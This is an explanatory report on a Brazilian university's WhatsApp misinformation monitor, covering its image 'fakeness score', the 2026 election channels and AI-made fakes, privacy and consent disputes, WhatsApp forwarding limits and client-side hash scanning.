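The number of shares or senders does not indicate whether an item is true. Reis, Murai and colleagues tried to rank images more usefully for fact-checkers with a "fakeness score", which estimates the probability that an image is false.

Their training examples came from the dataset that Reis and colleagues had released in 2020. For the Brazilian part, that team collected more than 100,000 images from fact-checking sites and compared them with the images from the groups using PDQ, a perceptual hash developed at Facebook that can match pictures even after someone has cropped them or added a little text. They also ran reverse image searches and confirmed each verdict by hand. They found 135 false images, which 919 users had posted 2,209 times in 184 groups.

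The training data for the score contained 4,524 distinct images from August to October 2018, and the 135 false ones made up 3% of them. For each image, the researchers computed 181 inputs:

- 139 describe the content, such as the number of faces, the punctuation of any text in the picture, and whether its words express anger.
- 8 describe the source, including which user and which group posted it first and whether the group leaned left or right.
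- 34 describe how it spread, both in the groups and on the web.

Ten of the more than 17,000 users were the first to post 23% of the false images, and nine of the 414 groups were the first to receive 44% of them.

The researchers compared three machine-learning methods. The best was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction. They tested it on images it had not seen during training, in lists of 200, and used two measures:

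Precision@k = (false images in the top k) ÷ k

Recall@k = (false images in the top k) ÷ (all false images in the list)

A list of 200 images contained about six false ones. The top ten by fakeness score included 1.7 of them on average, compared with about 1.1 in the top ten by share count. After checking 50 images, a fact-checker using the score would have found 71% of the false ones, compared with 53% using share counts. To find 80%, the fact-checker would need to check about 60 images instead of 100, which is the "40% less effort" that Reis, Murai and colleagues report. On average, more than eight of the top ten images by fakeness score would still not be known fakes.

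The saving may be smaller in practice because of how the images were labelled. An image counted as false only if it had appeared on a fact-checker's page, and the most informative of the model's 181 inputs was the number of web pages showing the image. Reis, Murai and colleagues don't mention excluding fact-checkers' pages from that number. If they included them, the model was partly detecting that somebody had already checked the image, which doesn't help with images that nobody has checked yet.

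Another difficulty is that a journalist checking the dashboard the morning after an image appears doesn't yet have the fourth most informative input, which is how much users shared the image in its first three days. The identities of the first user and group to share the image don't help with accounts and groups that appeared after 2018, so the researchers suggest leaving them out in those cases.

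They added the score to the monitor as an optional way to sort images, with a small thermometer showing the estimated probability. They left trials with real users for later, so it is unknown whether the score saved fact-checkers any time.

### Channels and AI-made fakes in 2026

There are no known news reports of UFMG monitoring the 2026 election. The team may still have done so, since it didn't publish its main results on the 2018 election until 2019. But much of the 2026 campaign took place outside the public WhatsApp groups that the original method covers.

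WhatsApp now has its own one-way channels. The largest political one in 2026 was Exército do Lula ("Lula's Army"), run by the federal deputy André Janones. *In Brazil, Lula's Army Fought Meta on Meta's Own Turf* (Görgen, 2026) reports that it had 10.5 million followers by 23 October, two days before Lula narrowly beat Flávio Bolsonaro in the second round. Janones gave followers daily missions, such as commenting on videos, pushing hashtags on X or searching Google for particular terms. Bolsonaro's side set up a rival channel, Tropa do Flávio ("Flávio's Troop"), which had 1.9 million followers when Lula's Army had passed 4.8 million.

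The TSE's technical staff found no fake news in the Lula's Army channel but found evidence of centralised coordination to inflate content online, as Alcântara (2026) reported in *Área técnica do TSE não vê fake news em canal*. Individual judges suspended the channel twice in three days before it returned.

On 16 October the court set out when a channel counts as part of a campaign. A channel could qualify if it received money, technical support or help from campaign staff, regularly exchanged material with the campaign, took instructions on what to post, or was advertised on a candidate's official profiles. Souza (2026) reported in *TSE impõe registro de canais de WhatsApp ligados a campanhas eleitorais* that campaigns would have to declare such channels to the court. Several of these criteria concern money and private contacts, which nobody could establish by reading a channel's posts.

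The court's vice-president, André Mendonça, drafted a stricter rule that was not adopted. It would have banned political channels with more than 200,000 users from 48 hours before the vote, on the grounds that there would be no time to answer unlawful posts. The court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, said he opposed changing the rules at the last minute and would not call a meeting about it, according to Estado de Minas' *TSE cogitou bloquear canais de WhatsApp de Lula e Flávio* (2026).

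Collecting posts from a channel should be easier than finding and joining hundreds of groups, and the UFMG team had already done it on Telegram. But the share count doesn't reflect audience size. An image that a user posts in 13 groups of 256 people reaches at most 3,328 people and gets a count of 13, while an image that Janones posts once to 10.5 million followers gets a count of 1. A ranking that included channels would need to account for audience size. Even then, it would miss followers who carried out a mission on Google or X, because that leaves no copy in any WhatsApp group.

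Lupa found 39 fakes made with AI in 2024, or 4.6% of its checks, and 159 in 2025, or 25%, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). Almost 45% of the 2025 cases had an ideological slant, up from 33%. The 4.6% and 25% are shares of what Lupa chose to check, and they imply that it made fewer checks in 2025, roughly 640 compared with 850. The increase in the number of cases is therefore more informative than the increase in their share.

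If people forward one AI-made video unchanged, the monitor can count it like any other file. But AI also makes it easy to produce fifty versions of the same false scene, which the monitor would list as fifty unrelated items with low counts. The text search in version 2.0 might connect the versions if they share a caption or a script. Lupa's figures don't measure how common this is.

The dashboard's reverse image search is also likely to help less with new AI-generated images, because they have no original to find. Many of the 2018 fakes reused old photographs, such as the 2012 picture of the hug, and a journalist could expose them by finding the original.

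WhatsApp's share of misinformation may also be shrinking. Almost 90% of the misinformation Lupa examined in 2024 had circulated on WhatsApp, but only 46% in 2025. Lupa thinks this is because more misinformation now appears on other platforms, including the video apps TikTok and Kwai, not because there is less of it on WhatsApp.

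## Disputes over consent, encryption and forwarding limits

By 2024 the UFMG team's phones were in more than 1,200 groups. In its descriptions of the system, the team does not mention telling the other members that a university was storing their messages.

The team responds that an administrator who posts an invitation link openly is asking strangers to join. The researchers also remove names and phone numbers, and only approved users can log in. Melo and colleagues add that ethics committees at MIT and the Max Planck Institute approved the group's WhatsApp studies. Silva and colleagues write that users of version 2.0 also sign terms of use and that the system complies with the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law.

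*Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020) reports that MIT's ethics committee approved the collection of the study's Indian data and waived informed consent. That approval may not cover the study's Brazilian data. The paper names no committee for those data, though a separate approval may exist.

The LGPD took effect in 2020 and classes political opinions as sensitive data. Research bodies can use such data for studies without consent if they anonymise it wherever possible. This exemption fits a university studying misinformation, but it less clearly justifies giving other people access to the data.

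Resende and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the system did not breach WhatsApp's privacy policy, under which everyone in a group can already see the other members' names and numbers. But WhatsApp's terms of service forbid collecting information about other users in unauthorised ways, which is hard to reconcile with software that copies whole groups from WhatsApp Web. The team's papers report no action by the company against the researchers.

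It is harder to find out what the members expect. Schaffner, Brohn and colleagues (2024), in *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data*, asked 334 WhatsApp users in the United States to imagine a researcher joining one of their chats through a public link. Most (92.5%) said the researcher should tell the members and get everyone's consent before collecting anything. But only 11.7% said they joined chats through public links, so most were probably picturing chats with friends and family. Someone who joins a group of 200 strangers to campaign for Bolsonaro presumably expects less privacy, but may still not expect a university to keep their messages for years.

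Barbosa and Milan, in *Do Not Harm in Private Chat Apps* (2019), recommend that researchers be open about their work, anonymise fully, and paraphrase messages instead of quoting them. Barbosa had joined a private group of activists opposed to Dilma Rousseff's impeachment in 2016, posted a message explaining the research, took the lack of objections as permission, and repeated the notice from time to time. Barbosa and Milan consider it unworkable to collect signed forms from more than 200 members, and say consent should be continually renegotiated.

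Their advice is for researchers who take part in one private group and get to know its members. If a notice were posted in 1,200 public groups, some administrators would remove the UFMG phone, and the groups with the most to hide might do so first. That would damage the data, but without a notice the members have no chance to refuse.

### Testing the safeguards

Replacing a phone number with a code protects people only if nobody can reverse the code. Silva and colleagues write that the system collects no names or numbers, but also that it stores the raw data from WhatsApp and counts how many different users posted each item. That count requires some lasting identifier for each sender. The numbers probably reach the server, and a later step removes them.

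The descriptions of the system leave out how it makes the codes. A Brazilian mobile number has a two-digit area code, a 9 and eight more digits, so each area code has 100 million possible numbers. If the system simply hashed the number, a computer could hash all 100 million in under a minute and find the match. The 2018 version kept area codes for mapping, so an attacker would know which 100 million to try. Random codes would prevent this if no record survived of which number each one replaced.

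Group names are a more practical problem. The dashboard names the groups where an item appeared, and the team's 2019 study of the campaign printed the name of the busiest one. Anyone with the name can look for the invitation link, join the group and see the members' phone numbers. Existing members can scroll back and see who posted the item. In their work on debunked images, Reis and colleagues classed group names as sensitive information and anonymised them in the public data, but the dashboard shows them to its users.

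The dashboard also shows messages in full. Fact-checkers need the exact wording, so paraphrases would make it useless to them. The text of a chain message that 105 people have posted doesn't identify any of those people. But an item can rank high with a single sender, like the image about polls in 2022 that one user posted in 13 groups. If the item is a voice message or a selfie, removing the phone number does little to hide the person. Silva and colleagues describe no blurring of faces. The team could reduce the risk by requiring a minimum number of senders before showing an item, but this would also hide what a few accounts were pushing hard, which is some of the most useful material on the site.

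The potential harm also depends on who can log in. In 2018 Resende and colleagues named public security agents among the intended users, as people able to check facts. *WhatsApp and political instability in Brazil* recounts that truck drivers organised roadblocks mainly through WhatsApp during their strike that year. A police officer with a login could have seen which groups were circulating a call to block a road. There is no evidence that this happened, but Barbosa and Milan worry about this kind of surveillance of activists.

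The 2024 version has an account type for regulators. Silva and colleagues don't explain what a regulator can see or whether anyone has such an account. Elsewhere in their paper, they write that only approved journalists and researchers have access.

### Asking users to donate their chats

Kiran Garimella, who co-wrote the script that the UFMG team used to join groups, later helped develop a tool that collects chats from people who agree to share them. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes the tool, which was piloted in India and Brazil. A field worker visits a possible donor, explains the study and asks the person to scan a code that links their WhatsApp account to the tool. The donor sees a list of their groups and deselects any they don't want to share. The tool excludes one-to-one chats and groups with fewer than four members or fewer than 15 messages in the past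 two weeks. It can copy two months of past messages and two months of new ones, and then disconnects. Donors usually get phone credit in return.

The tool also does more than the Monitor to hide identities. Software replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses before storing the text, and the researchers then delete the key that would reverse the replacement. They blur faces in pictures unless the picture appears in at least five groups and contains no personal data. People check the results before any analysis.

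If someone donates the data of a 200-person group, the other 199 members haven't consented. Garimella and Chauchard acknowledge this and rely on anonymisation to protect them. Most respondents to Schaffner and colleagues' survey would not accept that, since 96.1% wanted consent from every member even when only one took part in the study. Only 41% trusted their WhatsApp contacts to share data appropriately. Donated groups are also often private, so their members have more reason to expect privacy than people in a group with a public link. Although donation is fairer to the donor than the Monitor's method, it is arguably less fair to the other members.

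Data donation gives researchers access to private groups. In *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues studied hundreds of viral messages that participants in India, Indonesia and Colombia had agreed to share from such groups. Producing a daily national ranking this way would be expensive because every donor would need a home visit.

Schaffner and colleagues built an app that processes chats on the user's own phone and sends researchers only links and basic statistics, such as the number of messages per day. They tested it with ten people. They suggest that a similar app could compute perceptual hashes. Researchers could then count copies of an image without receiving anyone's messages, but a journalist would still need a copy of the image to check it.

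### Slowing viral messages

On 17 October 2018, eleven days before the runoff, Benevenuto, Lupa's director Cristina Tardáguila and Pablo Ortellado of the University of São Paulo published their New York Times op-ed. They asked WhatsApp for three changes until the vote, which Poynter (2018) listed:

- Let users forward a message to no more than five chats at once, as in India. The limit elsewhere was 20.
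- Reduce the number of contacts to whom a user can broadcast a message, then 256.
- Limit new groups to fewer than 256 members.

They were worried because, with a broadcast limit of 256 contacts, a message could reach 256 × 256 = 65,536 people in two steps if each recipient sent it to 256 others. None of the three changes would require anyone to read messages or judge whether they are true, so they would slow accurate news and ordinary campaigning as much as hoaxes.

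WhatsApp replied that there wasn't enough time. It already had the lower limit working in India, but such a change reaches people only when they update the app. That month Facebook's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* (2018) listed the company's other measures, including labelling forwarded messages, giving group administrators more control, working with Comprova and running a public education campaign.

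WhatsApp adopted the first proposal three months after the election. In January 2019, it extended the five-chat limit to all users and wrote in an update to *More changes to forwarding* (2018) that a six-month test had significantly reduced forwarding. Nieman Lab reported that Ortellado welcomed the change and again asked for limits on broadcasts and group size. In 2022, however, WhatsApp raised the maximum group size to 1,024.

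Benevenuto told Poynter (2019) that nobody knew whether WhatsApp had tested the forwarding limit of five. The company had described a test, but its update gave no figures for outsiders to check. The UFMG group therefore ran a simulation, in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, using groups it had monitored in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The researchers linked groups that shared a member and kept only the largest connected part of each network, which in Brazil contained 65% of the 414 groups.

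They then treated a message like an infection. A user is "susceptible" before receiving it, "exposed" after receiving it and "infected" after forwarding it. The simulation works as follows:

1. One user, chosen at random, sends the message to some of their groups, up to the forwarding limit.
2. Everyone in those groups becomes exposed.
3. In each round, exposed users have a fixed chance of forwarding the message to their own groups, up to the same limit.
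4. The rounds continue until the message stops spreading or every user has forwarded it.

The researchers tried forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256, and varied the chance of forwarding from 0.1% to 100%. In their results, they report that lower limits slowed the message by about a factor of ten however viral it was, but in their conclusion they put the slowdown at up to a factor of a hundred compared with the limit of 256. The limits did not stop a highly viral message from reaching the whole network.

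Some simple arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose that each group has 100 other members, that people forward a message only once, and that they always use the full limit. Then:

New forwarders per forwarder = limit × 100 × chance of forwarding

| Chance that a member forwards the message | Limit of 20 | Limit of 5 | Limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 200 | 50 | 10 |

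A message keeps growing when the number is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. Cutting the limit from 20 to 5 stops the least viral message in the table but not the other two, because each forward to a group reaches a hundred people. These numbers overstate the spread, since groups share members and most users belong to only a few groups. A limit of five makes no difference to those users and mainly slows the few who connect many groups.

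The basic simulation is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody loses interest, so people who ignore the message in one round may still forward it in a later one. On a connected network, the message therefore reaches everyone eventually, whatever the forwarding limit. The researchers also ran a version in which messages expire. With a limit of five and a 10% chance of forwarding, a message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users in all three countries.

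A 10% chance is very high. Nearly 80% of the real images appeared only once, and the misinformation images from the 2018 campaign averaged about 14 posts each. The simulation is good evidence that a forwarding limit of five can't contain an exceptionally viral message, but it doesn't show how many hoaxes are that viral.

WhatsApp has since tightened the limit. It labels a message "forwarded many times" after five forwards, and in April 2020 it restricted these messages to one chat at a time. When it announced the change, it said its earlier limits had cut forwarding by 25% worldwide. Since 2022 users have been able to forward any message that already has the "forwarded" label to only one group at a time.

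WhatsApp can enforce its forwarding limits without reading messages because each message carries a hidden counter that goes up whenever someone forwards it, as WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains. The counter doesn't record who sent the message. But if someone saves a picture and posts it as a new message, the count starts again from zero.

Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, studied the effects of WhatsApp's forwarding limits using about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups. They found that users could easily get around the limits, and that 59% of the duplicates of content flagged as "forwarded many times" lacked the flag. Some of these duplicates may lack it for reasons other than evasion, because a picture can spread along several paths. If one copy is on its sixth forward and another is on its second, only the first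 should have the flag. In either case, the one-chat limit doesn't apply to most copies of the content it is meant to slow.

The flag may not work well as a warning either. According to Cox (2023), researchers at Loughborough University interviewed 102 users of messaging apps in Britain and found that people often misunderstood its purpose.

### Flagging debunked images on the phone

Forwarding limits treat true and false messages alike. Reis and colleagues proposed a way to single out known falsehoods. They took the false images in their Brazilian and Indian election data and compared the date of each post with the date of the first fact-check:

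| | False images | Posts | Posts after the fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 135 | 2,209 | 40.7% |
| India | 205 | 2,944 | 82.2% |

One Indian image was posted 1,089 times after its fact-check, and excluding that image lowers the Indian share to 71.7%. A warning system could have prevented at most these percentages of the images' posts, and only if every phone had received the fact-check at once and every user had heeded the warning. In Brazil, most of the posts came before any agency had published a fact-check.

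Under the proposal, WhatsApp would keep a list of perceptual hashes of debunked images and send it to every phone. When a user tried to send an image, the app would compute its hash and compare it with the list before encrypting the message. If the hash matched, the app could show a warning or refuse to send the image. The recipient's phone would decrypt the image and make the same check, and could block further forwarding. The encryption between the phones would not change.

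Reis and colleagues suggest compressing the list of hashes with a Bloom filter, a compact way of testing whether an item is in a set. But a Bloom filter finds only exact matches, so phones would need the full list to catch cropped or otherwise altered copies. That should be feasible, since each hash is 32 bytes and 100,000 would take only 3.2 megabytes.

Security researchers call this kind of check client-side scanning, and many oppose it. Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve others set out the case in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), after Apple announced a plan to check iPhone photos for images of child abuse. They argue that encryption is of little use if software inspects a message before encrypting it. Once the software is on every phone, a government can demand additions to the list, and users can't tell from a hash what picture it stands for. People who want to evade the check can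 alter an image until it no longer matches, while innocent images may match by accident. In an election, whoever controls the list could block an opponent's material.

Reis and colleagues had already answered part of this. The matching happens on the phone, so WhatsApp doesn't need to learn what anyone sends, and the company already scans unencrypted material such as profile photos. They concede that the new component would create more opportunities for security breaches. Another possible reply is that debunked images, unlike images of child abuse, are already public, so WhatsApp could publish the full list with a link to each fact-check. Outsiders could then compute the hashes themselves and look for entries that didn't belong.

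However, Reis and colleagues also suggest that Facebook could keep statistics on matches and on users who repeatedly send debunked images. If a particular user's phone reports a match, the company learns what that person sent, which end-to-end encryption is supposed to prevent. The proposal is much easier to defend if the phone shows a warning and reports nothing.

WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said in 2021 that the app would not adopt Apple's system. WhatsApp had introduced a milder measure in 2020, a button that lets users search the web for the contents of a viral message. The button does not use a list of banned images, but it helps only people who already doubt what they have received.
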